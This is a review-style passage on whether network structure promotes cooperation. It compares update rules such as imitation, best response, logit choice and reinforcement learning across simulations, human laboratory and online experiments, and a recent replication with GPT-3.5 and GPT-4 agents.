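Maciejewski et al. (2014) described an emerging consensus that uneven networks help cooperation. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) describes a consensus in the mathematical literature that they hinder it. Both descriptions are fair, because the simulations behind the first consensus mostly sum payoffs and use strong selection, while the mathematical work Wang builds on averages payoffs and uses weak selection.

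Wang keeps averaged payoffs and weak selection, and starts from the model of *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, where any weight on one's own payoff made cooperation harder. In Wang's version, players differ in how many neighbours they consult and how much weight they give their own information.

On scale-free networks with a fixed total amount of information, cooperation needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) when hubs consulted more neighbours than others. Cooperation also became easier when hubs gave more weight to their own payoffs, provided that the average weight was not too low. If the other players' weight was fixed at a high level, raising the hubs' weight first increased the b/c needed for cooperation and then reduced it. A large enough weight could help cooperation more than if hubs ignored their own payoffs. On networks with equal degrees, it made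 no difference which players had the larger weights, and cooperation did best when everyone consulted the same number of neighbours.

A likely explanation is that a moderate weight mainly adds to the competition between neighbours, which cooperators lose. A hub with a weight close to 1 rarely changes its strategy, so its neighbours have time to copy it, which benefits a cooperating hub but not a defecting one. This would be Santos and Pacheco's mechanism, except that hubs would keep their strategies because of their high weights, not their higher total payoffs.

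Stubbornness alone can also decide the outcome. If cooperators give more weight to their own information than defectors do, cooperators win under weak selection almost regardless of the payoffs. This does little to explain why cooperation is advantageous, since defectors would likewise win if they were more stubborn.

Wang compared the model with one day of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The network had 464,853 developers, and the 5% with the most collaborators counted as hubs. Cooperation meant working on projects that belonged to others. A hub's weight on its own information combined how consistently it behaved and how often it rejected outsiders' contributions. Consulting neighbours meant starring or reviewing the work of direct collaborators. The average cooperation rate among a hub's collaborators was:

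| | Low weight on own information | High weight on own information |
|---|---|---|
| Hub consulted no collaborators | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Hub consulted at least one | 0.444 | 0.544 |

When Wang compared hubs with similar activity and numbers of collaborators within the same group of projects, the association with the hub's weight remained, but the association with consulting was no longer clear. These data only weakly support the model. Rejecting code is very different from comparing one's payoff with a neighbour's, and Wang did not measure payoffs or observe anyone copying a more successful developer. A well-run project might both attract contributors and have maintainers who reject poor work.

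### When players often change at random

So far in this section, players have changed strategy mainly by copying. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, studied players who mostly switch for reasons unrelated to their neighbours and only occasionally copy them through pairwise comparison. Close to half the players then cooperate at any time, and the question is whether copying pushes the share above or below one half.

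With summed payoffs and weak selection, the answer depends on the network only through κ, the mean of two numbers: the average degree, and the average number of neighbours that players' neighbours have. Their condition for copying to favour cooperation is

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1),

where R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Hubs raise κ, because they appear in many neighbourhoods, and a higher κ lowers the right-hand side. If players have four neighbours on average and their neighbours have 12, κ is 8 and the requirement is 1.29. If everyone has four, it is 1.67.

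In the donation game, however, the left-hand side is (b − c)/(b + c), which is always below 1, while the right-hand side is always above 1. Hubs therefore ease the condition, but never enough for a donation game to meet it. This is because random changes break up the clusters. When copying is the only source of change, clustering makes up for the help that a defector receives from a neighbouring cooperator. Without clusters, the defector's payoff exceeds the cooperator's by b + kc instead of kc when both have k neighbours. With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the gap is 9 instead of 4.

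Mittal and colleagues also simulated stronger selection. In a prisoner's dilemma on uneven networks, pairwise comparison could favour cooperation when random changes were rare, and stronger selection made this easier, probably because of the hubs. When random changes were frequent, pairwise comparison did not favour cooperation at any strength of selection.

Their simulations of frequent change used an extreme setting, in which a player chosen to update switched at random 90% of the time. But they argue that outside influences dominate much of human behaviour. If they are right, the advantage of hubs would be hard to find among people even if people copied successful neighbours, because it depends on neighbours keeping the strategy they copied.

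## What happens when players look only at their own payoffs?

Players who copy a successful neighbour judge an action by what someone else earned from it, but players can also judge actions by their own payoffs. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call update rules "extrinsic" if players look at other players' payoffs, and "intrinsic" if players compare their own payoff with what another action would have earned them or with an aspiration level. Best response and aspiration-based learning are both intrinsic.

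In the donation game, a player with k neighbours gains kc by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. Under best response, every cooperator therefore defects the first time it revises its choice, and no defector ever switches back. With 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at first, and a 10% chance of revising in each round, about 26 cooperators remain after 50 rounds and almost certainly none after 150. Neither the shape of the network nor b affects this. Even the blocks and stars that survive under imitate-the-best disappear, because each member with eight neighbours would earn 8c more by defecting. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) points out that the result also holds for every other prisoner's dilemma, since defection is the better reply to either action.

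### Players who sometimes choose the worse action

Best response assumes that players never make mistakes. Under the logit rule, players are more likely to choose better actions, but not certain to. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, suggest that this randomness may reflect fluctuating payoffs, players' errors, or their willingness to accept a loss in the hope of finding something better.

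A player with m cooperating neighbours earns mb − kc by cooperating and mb by defecting. The probability that it cooperates is therefore

exp(β(mb − kc)) / [exp(β(mb − kc)) + exp(βmb)] = 1/(1 + exp(βkc)).

The help from neighbours, mb, cancels.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, prove what this means for a whole population. They call a game additive if a player's gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. In such a game each player ends up cooperating with a fixed probability of its own, independently of everyone else, so the population behaves like a collection of separate biased coins. The donation game on a network is additive, with a gain of kc for each player. For c = 1 and β = 0.1 the probabilities are:

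| Number of neighbours | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players respond to summed payoffs | 48% | 40% | 27% | 0.005% |
| Players respond to average payoff per neighbour | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |

Raising b/c from 2 to 5,000 would not change any of these figures, and no player cooperates more than half the time. With summed payoffs, hubs cooperate least because they gain the most from defecting, although they were the main support for cooperation under imitation. Cooperators also do not cluster, because players choose independently. On a network where everyone has the same degree, a cooperator has on average no more cooperating neighbours than a defector, so it loses the extra act of help it received under random copying. Differences in how often players revise their strategies have no effect in the long run.

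The cooperation in the first row of the table comes from players having few neighbours rather than from network reciprocity. If everyone has four neighbours, 40% cooperate, whereas practically nobody does in a well-mixed population of 1,000, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 4c in the first case and 999c in the second. If the players with four neighbours met four new people every round, 40% of them would still cooperate. Testing whether fixed neighbours help therefore requires holding the number of neighbours constant or averaging the payoffs.

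With summed payoffs, the spread of degrees also has a small effect. At β = 0.5, 12% of players cooperate if everyone has four neighbours. If half the players have two neighbours and half have six, 16% cooperate, because having two neighbours instead of four raises cooperation more than having six lowers it. Who is linked to whom still has no effect.

Most prisoner's dilemmas are not additive. In a common textbook version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. With four neighbours and β = 0.1, a player cooperates 40% of the time if none of them cooperate and 31% of the time if all do. Unlike in an additive game, the neighbours' choices affect the player's, but they work against clusters of cooperators because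 players cooperate less when more of their neighbours cooperate.

### Best response in snowdrift and the stag hunt

Defection is always the best response in a prisoner's dilemma, so the interesting cases are games in which the best response depends on what the neighbours do. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez tested best response on the same set of games as in their work on imitation. They compared a well-mixed population with grids, random networks, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-distance ones) and two kinds of scale-free network. They started with a third, a half or two thirds of the players cooperating.

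In each round, each player had only a 10% chance of revising their strategy. If everyone revised at once in snowdrift, where the best reply is the opposite of what others do, the whole population could swing back and forth between cooperation and defection.

When half the players started as cooperators, all the networks gave almost the same result as the well-mixed population in every type of game. Running the simulations ten times longer, lowering the revision probability to 1% or updating one player at a time made no difference. The network was bound to have little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but this was less obvious in snowdrift and the stag hunt, where it had strongly affected imitators.

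The exception was the stag hunt on a grid when a third or two thirds of players cooperated at the start. In a well-mixed stag hunt, cooperation takes over only if enough players cooperate at first. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, for example, the share has to exceed 43%, so a population that starts with a third cooperating ends in full defection. Roca and his co-authors simulated the same game on a 100 × 100 grid with eight neighbours per player. Isolated cooperators died out first, but the larger clusters then grew until everyone cooperated.

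The clusters grow where their borders have a step. A defector at a straight border has three cooperating neighbours. It would earn 3 + 5 × (−0.6) = 0 by cooperating and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by defecting, so it keeps defecting. The cooperator facing it has five cooperating neighbours and keeps cooperating. A defector in the corner of a step has four cooperating neighbours. It would earn 1.6 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so it switches. This moves the step along by one place and puts the next defector in the same position, so the whole row switches to cooperation one player at a time.

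Half of the corner player's neighbours cooperate, so cooperating gives that player a higher payoff if S > T − 1. The same condition decides the outcome in a well-mixed population that starts with half the players cooperating, but on grids it applies largely regardless of the starting share. This can also hurt cooperators, because in some stag hunts a well-mixed population that starts with two thirds cooperating would keep cooperating, while cooperators on a grid would lose ground at their borders. In the donation game S is negative and T − 1 is positive, so cooperators always lose ground.

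When each player had eight neighbours, some runs ended in a mixture because all the borders had become straight or diagonal and stopped moving. These runs became rare as the population grew. Random and scale-free networks showed a weaker version of the effect, which Roca and colleagues could not explain.

Snowdrift is a second exception, although it disappears in averages over many games. In 2005, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, put best-responding players on a 100 × 100 grid, with four or eight neighbours each. Their players knew what their neighbours did but not what they earned. In this game shovelling is worthwhile if few enough neighbours shovel. The critical share is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c), and a well-mixed population settles at exactly this share. On the grid with eight neighbours the results were:

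| b/c | r | Well-mixed population | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 80% | about 70% |
| 1.125 | 0.8 | 20% | about 30% |

The grid lowers cooperation when shovelling takes little effort relative to the benefit (high b/c) and raises it when shovelling takes a lot (low b/c). This happens because a player can only have a whole number of cooperating neighbours. Suppose b/c is 1.01. In a well-mixed population, 2% of players shovel. On the grid, a player whose eight neighbours all stay in their cars does better to shovel, so every player who stays in the car must have a neighbour who shovels. One shoveller can serve itself and at most eight others, so at least one player in nine must shovel. By the same reasoning, when b/c is 50, the share who shovel is 99% in a well-mixed population but at most eight in nine on the grid.

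Sysi-Aho and his co-authors contrasted this with Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 result that cooperation under the replicator rule died out on a grid when r was high. Roca and his co-authors reproduced both results. Averaged over all snowdrift games, however, best response on the grid gave the same amount of cooperation as a well-mixed population, because the gains at one end of the range cancelled the losses at the other. In their review, Roca and colleagues note that the steps in the cooperation level depended mostly on the average number of neighbours and varied only slightly between types of network.

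### Seven update rules on the same networks

Results for different update rules are hard to compare because they usually come from different models. Cimini and Sánchez avoided this by running seven rules in one model. Each player cooperates with probability p, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1. An imitator copies a neighbour's p instead of its last action. Under most rules, players update p every ten rounds.

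The artificial networks, with 1,000 players and ten neighbours each on average, were a grid, a random network, a scale-free network and a "well-mixed" case, in which a random network changed all its links after every round. This last case keeps the number of neighbours at about ten, so it allows the fair comparison described above. Two real networks were also included: the e-mail contacts of 1,133 people at a Spanish university, and 10,679 users of an encryption program. In the donation game with b/c = 3 the outcomes were:

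| Update rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs | Cooperation in the long run | Depends on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Yes | None on most networks, a little where there are hubs | Yes |
| Fermi rule with few mistakes | Yes | None on most networks, a little where there are hubs | Yes |
| Death-birth (player competes for its own place) | Yes | Some on every fixed network, none if well-mixed | Yes |
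| Imitate-the-best | Yes | Some on every fixed network, none if well-mixed | Yes |
| Voter model | No | About half, averaged over runs | No |
| Best response | No | None | No |
| Reinforcement learning, middling aspiration level | No | 30–40% | No |

Under the voter model, payoffs have no influence, so a random one of the starting values of p eventually takes over. The average over many runs is therefore one half in any game. The Fermi rule gave nearly the same result when players made many mistakes, so players have to compare payoffs fairly accurately before the network makes a visible difference.

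In their best-response model, Cimini and Sánchez let players change p by only 0.01 at a time, because otherwise everyone would have defected at once. In the donation game, p fell to 0 on every network. In the weak game (S = P), some cooperation remained and declined only slowly, because a player with no cooperating neighbours earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect, and so has no reason to lower p. The remaining cooperation depended more on the size of the network than on its type. It is an artefact of the tie between S and P, and vanishes if S is even slightly lower than P.

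Under reinforcement learning, players compared their average payoff per neighbour with their aspiration level after each round. This was the only rule that produced a stable, intermediate level of cooperation regardless of the population's starting state.

Suppose a player has ten neighbours and an aspiration level of 0.5, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection (0) and mutual cooperation (1). If nobody cooperates, everyone earns 0 and is dissatisfied with defecting, so cooperation rises. If six neighbours cooperate, a defector earns 0.9 per neighbour and is satisfied, while a cooperator earns 0.4 and is not, so cooperation falls. The two tendencies balanced when 30–40% of actions were cooperative. With an aspiration level of 1.25, which even mutual cooperation does not satisfy, the balance was close to one half. The network also had no effect when players adjusted their aspirations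 to their recent payoffs.

Cimini and Sánchez attribute this to learners ignoring other players' actions and payoffs. That cannot be the full explanation, because a learner's own payoff depends on what its neighbours do. Using average payoffs probably matters too. If payoffs were summed and everybody had the same aspiration level, a defector with many neighbours would be easier to satisfy than one with few, so the number of links would start to make a difference.

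The seven rules also cannot show whether comparing payoffs without copying would produce network reciprocity, because every rule that uses neighbours' payoffs is a copying rule. The voter model shows that copying alone does not produce network reciprocity.

### How general is the pattern?

Cimini and Sánchez conclude that network reciprocity is absent whenever players ignore the payoffs of others. This follows from the algebra for best response and logit choice in the donation game, apart from the effect of a player's own degree. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from simulations with a limited range of payoffs and aspiration levels. The conclusion does not hold for games in general, since snowdrift and the stag hunt are counterexamples.

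Szabó and Borsos split the payoffs of a two-action game into a part that depends only on the player's own action, a part that depends only on the other player's action, and a part that rewards or penalises matching. Only the matching part can make a player's choice depend on its neighbours. It is positive in the stag hunt, negative in snowdrift and zero in the donation game, where a player loses c if it cooperates and gains b if the other player does.

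When players gain only by matching their neighbours, the structure of the network can determine whether a common standard lasts. Suppose neighbours want to use the same unit of length, and metres and yards are equally good. Under logit choice, players don't compare their payoffs with their neighbours', and the population behaves like the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that this model has a critical level of noise on a square grid. Below that level, most of a large population can settle on the same unit, but above it no common standard lasts. On a ring, any noise eventually breaks a large population into stretches that use different units.

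Adding a third option to the game can also make the network matter. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) studies a snowdrift game in which players can also solve the problem just for themselves, as a stranded driver might by paying for a tow. Clearing the snow costs 2c for one player alone or c each for two players together. The individual solution costs between c and 2c and helps nobody else. Players followed the logit rule, usually on a grid of 10,000 players with four neighbours each.

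When the individual solution was cheap, everyone chose it. For cooperation to survive, shovelling has to be the best choice for a player with just one shovelling neighbour. With four neighbours such a player earns 4b − 7c by shovelling, b by waiting and 4b minus four times the individual cost by arranging its own way out. Shovelling is best if b is above 7c/3 and the individual solution costs more than 7c/4. For other numbers of neighbours the same reasoning gives:

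| Neighbours | Cooperation needs b above | and an individual solution costing more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3c | 1.5c |
| 4 | 2.33c | 1.75c |
| 8 | 2.14c | 1.88c |

The simulations agreed well with these thresholds when players made no mistakes, though with four neighbours cooperation could survive against a lower-cost individual solution once b was above 3c. Small neighbourhoods thus let cooperators withstand a lower-cost alternative but require a larger benefit. Rewiring up to 15% of the links did not change the thresholds, so they depend here on the number of neighbours and not on how they are connected. In an earlier study with imitation, Takesue found that networks widened the range of games in which cooperators survived.

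The two kinds of rule can also have opposite effects. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) describes a game in which a grid harmed cooperation when players imitated each other, and best response undid the harm.

Looking only at one's own payoff doesn't always harm cooperation. Suppose four people can each put 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by 5 and shares equally. Each contribution returns 1.25 to the person who makes it, so contributing leaves them better off. But anyone who keeps the 1 earns more than the contributors, because everyone gets the same share. Players who compare payoffs will copy the one who kept the money, while players who look only at their own will contribute. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster and colleagues prove that extrinsic rules, which use others' payoffs, place an upper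 limit on cooperation in well-mixed populations where defectors out-earn cooperators, and show that intrinsic rules, which use only a player's own payoffs, can exceed it. Comparing payoffs therefore favours cooperators only under particular conditions, such as those that clustering creates on a network.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the finding about reinforcement learning may not apply to every kind of learner. Takesue notes that reinforcement learners in recent simulations often sustain cooperation in compact clusters, much as imitators do. Cimini and Sánchez modelled learners who used only their own last action and payoff, so their results do not cover players who also remember what their neighbours did.

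## Do fixed networks make people cooperate more?

Experimenters can control who plays with whom and what everyone earns, but not how players update their strategies. The most direct test of network reciprocity therefore compares players who keep the same neighbours with players who get new ones every round. Both groups play the same game with the same number of neighbours, but clusters of cooperators can build up only when neighbours are fixed.

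For several years, experiments of this kind found no lasting difference. Rand, Nowak and colleagues then found one in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They argued that most earlier experiments had used games in which the theory does not predict a difference.

### Small networks

In an early laboratory study, *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007), people played a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma on different fixed networks. In the coordination game, players on every network tended towards the option that pays best if everyone picks it, most often on the small-world network. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was hard to reach, according to the summary in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012).

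Kirchkamp and Nagel, also in 2007, put players on circles and in groups without telling them the payoffs. Each round, players saw their own and their neighbours' choices and earnings, and had to work out the game from these. Cooperation did not stabilise, even though the benefit of cooperating was five times its cost and some players had only four neighbours.

Traulsen et al. (2010) used four-by-four grids with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. Cooperation started high whether neighbours were fixed or changed every round, and it did not stay any higher when they were fixed.

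Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of ten rounds, 24 players received some money and decided how much to contribute. The software multiplied each contribution and split it equally between the contributor and that player's five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate cliques of six people, where all of a player's neighbours are connected to each other, to a random network where hardly any are. Every network looked the same to the players, since each of them saw five others. Average contributions did not differ significantly between networks.

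All five networks were fixed, so the result concerns the pattern of links, not the effect of keeping the same neighbours. Suri and Watts also added artificial players that always contributed either everything or nothing. Those that contributed everything raised the contributions of their direct neighbours but not of players further away, so there was little spread of cooperation for the wider network to affect.

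In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) report that cooperation failed on a fixed network and survived only when players could change their links often. People dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, which made cooperation worthwhile. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) found a similar benefit from letting players change partners. This differs from network reciprocity, which is supposed to work even when players can't choose their partners.

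### Nowak and May's grid, with people

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, tried to repeat Nowak and May's simulation as closely as possible with human players. They put 169 students at a university in Madrid on a virtual 13 × 13 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had eight neighbours. Earlier experiments had used networks about a tenth of that size, which left little room for clusters to form.

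Neighbours played the weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. Each player chose one action for all eight neighbours and then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. The instructions called the actions blue and yellow and never mentioned a prisoner's dilemma. The same people played three parts in a row:

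| Part | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 47 | Above 50% | About 20% |
| 2 | New every round | 60 | About 20% | About 20% |
| 3 | Fixed, in new positions | 58 | 32% | About 20% |

Cooperation was higher at first with fixed neighbours, but not by the end. In the first part, it declined over about 25 rounds. If everyone had cooperated, each player would have earned 56 cents a round.

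Grujić and her co-authors also simulated imitate-the-best on the same grid with the same payoffs. Depending on the starting arrangement, the simulated players ended up with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, and never near 20%.

Committed cooperators hardly clustered either. In the first part, only three people cooperated more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and no two of them were neighbours. In the third part there were nine, who had an average of 1.3 committed cooperators among their neighbours, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Grujić and colleagues consider nine people too few to conclude that committed cooperators clustered.

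### A grid and an uneven network

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated players who behaved as the Madrid students had. Cooperation reached the same level on every network, including scale-free ones. Some of these researchers then tested this prediction on people.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, who all played online at the same time. They placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were the same as in Madrid. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds with the same number of neighbours but new ones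 each round.

With fixed neighbours, cooperation began at about 60% on both networks, fell quickly to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. With changing neighbours, it was low from the first round. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who used these data as a benchmark for language models, give the averages over all rounds:

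| | Grid | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| New neighbours every round | 29.2% | 32.2% |

Cooperation was about eight points higher with fixed neighbours, but the fixed part always came first, so it includes the early rounds, when players were optimistic. In Madrid, where players returned to fixed neighbours after the reshuffled part, most of a similar gap disappeared within the game. Cooperation was three to four points higher on the uneven network than on the grid in both rows, so this difference does not seem to depend on fixed links. Gracia-Lázaro and his co-authors attribute it to the two populations starting slightly differently.

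The experiment is weaker evidence about hubs. The pupils did not see the summed payoffs that give hubs their influence in the simulations of Santos and Pacheco. The screen scaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours, according to the instructions reproduced in a supplement to Gracia-Lázaro et al. (2012). For example, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, earns 70, but a neighbour with two links sees 70/16 × 2 = 8.75. A defector with two links and one cooperating neighbour earns 10, so to that neighbour the hub looks less successful than the defector, although it earns seven times as much.

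This scaling kept players from guessing how many neighbours others had, and it removed most of the advantage that hubs have in models with summed payoffs. The similar results on the two networks therefore do not refute those models, but they show that uneven links alone did not help these players cooperate.

### Rings with few neighbours and large benefits

Rand and his co-authors arranged players of the donation game in a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60. After every round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings.

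In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in rings of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. Seven groups kept the same positions throughout, and six were reshuffled every round. Cooperation stayed high in the fixed rings but declined in the reshuffled ones, and the difference was significant in the second half of the game (p ≈ 0.04).

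The second experiment recruited 1,163 people on Mechanical Turk and set both the number of neighbours (k) and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) to 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. Each combination had four groups of about 24 players, and the game lasted 15 rounds. Only three combinations satisfy b/c > k: two neighbours with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a ratio of 6. In these, cooperation fell at first but was stable over the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. By the last round, cooperation was significantly higher where b/c was above k than where the two were equal, and there was no significant difference between combinations where b/c equalled k and those where it was below k.

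A higher b/c makes cooperation more attractive on any network, and that alone might explain why the three favourable combinations succeeded. The differences remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, though the last-round difference was then only just significant. They also ran the three favourable combinations with reshuffled neighbours, and cooperation declined.

Unlike in Madrid, cooperators in the favourable rings clustered. They had a clearly larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, while in the other rings the two shares were about the same. Clustering closed most of the gap in earnings. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators where b/c was k or less. Where b/c was higher, they did not, but cooperators did not clearly out-earn them either.

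These results are good evidence that fixed neighbours can help people keep cooperating. The evidence for an exact threshold at k is weaker, because it comes from 15 rounds of play. Cooperation in Madrid took about 25 rounds to settle, and Rand and his co-authors found no decline over seven rounds, which is a short time for judging whether cooperation is stable.

### Could the earlier experiments have shown an effect?

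The payoffs 10, 7, 0 and 0 do not form a donation game, so they have no single b/c. Against a cooperator, cooperating costs a player 3 and gives the other player 7. Against a defector, it costs nothing and gives the other player 10. Rand and his co-authors use a general formula instead:

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

where R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T and S are as before. In a donation game the formula gives b/c. Here it gives 17/3, or 5.67, which is the average benefit of cooperating (8.5) divided by its average cost (1.5).

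The table lists the ratios they give for earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Above k? | Players saw neighbours' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 10 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Traulsen and co-authors | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | No | Yes |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | 3.25 on average | 2 | No | No |
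| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No | No |
| Wang, Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.2 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Yes, scaled |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | Yes, scaled |

In four of these experiments, players did not know what their neighbours earned, so they could not have copied the successful ones. Rand and his co-authors would not expect stable cooperation there even with b/c above k. Dercole and colleagues doubt that people copy, but in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, the published version of their paper, they accept the explanation that most experiments did not meet the condition.

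The explanation works well for the small experiments, but for the Madrid grid it depends on which update rule the experiment was meant to test. The condition b/c > k applies to death-birth updating under weak selection, whereas the Madrid experiment was modelled on Nowak and May, whose players copied the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. Under that rule, cooperators on such a grid advance along a straight border if T is below 5/3 of the payoff for mutual cooperation, and in Madrid it was 10/7 of that payoff. If the students had followed the same rule, cooperation could have spread to nearly everyone, as it did in many of the simulations.

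Under death-birth updating, the network can still be expected to have an effect when the condition is not met. Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection equation, applied to the payoffs 10, 7, 0 and 0, predicts a stable mixture with 33% cooperators if everyone has eight neighbours and 83% if everyone has four, compared with none in a well-mixed population. The translated ratio exceeds k exactly when the predicted share of cooperators exceeds one half. The theory behind the condition therefore predicts a difference in Madrid too, although populations change slowly under weak selection and 50 rounds may not be enough to see it.

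The experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and his co-authors is the hardest case for the explanation, because their grid met the condition and still ended at about 30% cooperation. One of the two answers Rand and his co-authors give is that the study used each network only once, so it has just two independent observations. That is a fair statistical point, but each network had more than 600 people, and both behaved alike.

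Their other answer is that school pupils may have experimented more than adults, where experimenting means switching to an action that none of one's neighbours is using. In the models, this breaks up clusters and raises the required b/c. In the favourable rings, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, the required b/c rises from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four. In the other rings the rate was 14.1%, at which a b/c of 5.67 would probably not be enough for four neighbours. The pupils may well have experimented that much. If so, b/c > k no longer predicts much by itself, because one also has to know how often players will experiment, and in the rings that varied with the payoffs.

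The required ratio is also higher in small groups. Chen's formula for finite networks gives a threshold of 5.5 for 24 players with four neighbours each, and 6 for 20 players. The groups on Mechanical Turk ranged from 15 to 34 people, so in some of them a ratio of 6 with four neighbours would not have been enough. With two neighbours the threshold was easily met, since even a group of eight needs a ratio of only 3.

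### What else could explain the rings

Fixed neighbours allow clusters to form and let people reward and punish each other, and reshuffling prevents both. Rand and his co-authors reply that cooperation declined in the earlier experiments and in their own unfavourable rings, even though players there had fixed neighbours too. Repeated interaction alone is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. It might still be enough when the benefit is large and there are few neighbours. Having few neighbours would help because players choose one action for all of them, so they cannot punish one without hurting the rest.

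People respond to having a fixed partner even without a network. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* (2022), a reanalysis, reports that 29 of 57 people with one fixed partner ended up splitting the gains about equally, compared with 22 of 96 whose partners changed. In the network game, participants mostly defected whatever the others did.

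A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives b and gives up kc. It therefore earns more than zero, the payoff if everyone defected, if and only if b/c > k. In the first ring experiment, such a player gained 60 points and gave up 20. With six neighbours and a ratio of 4, it would gain 40 and give up 60. People who copy nobody but cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would therefore produce the same threshold. Rand and his co-authors raise this possibility.

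To see how personality affects groups, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, repeated the 50-round ring experiment with 190 students in Southampton, again with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. They used a questionnaire to identify the quarter of students who scored highest on psychopathic traits, then formed groups in which none, about a fifth or about half of the members were high scorers.

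Their basic statistical model implies that a typical player cooperated in about 70% of rounds in groups with no high scorers, 62% where a fifth of the players were high scorers and 49% where half were. All three rates are well above the 20–30% seen in the Spanish experiments. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable in the groups with high scorers but fell in the groups without any, where it had been highest. Testori and her co-authors suggest that Rand's groups may have been more stable because they were larger, but his 50-round groups also averaged only about eight people. The study confirms that people cooperate a good deal in this game, but it had no reshuffled control, so it doesn't show that the fixed ring is the reason.

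Research since 2020 has not settled the dispute. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, gives a low benefit-to-cost ratio as only one possible reason for the earlier failures. Others are the number and position of the first cooperators, and people learning from others that free-riding is profitable. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, compared players on a grid who could see their neighbours' earnings with players who could not, but they were studying how people decide, not whether fixed neighbours increase cooperation. A decisive experiment would need many large groups, a benefit-to-cost ratio well above k, a separate control in which neighbours are reshuffled, and more than 15 rounds.

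### Language models in place of people

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models that were told to pretend to be human, in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the values of k and b/c. In the 50-round design, GPT-4 cooperated more with reshuffled neighbours than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people did. In the shorter design, it cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and much less when it had more.

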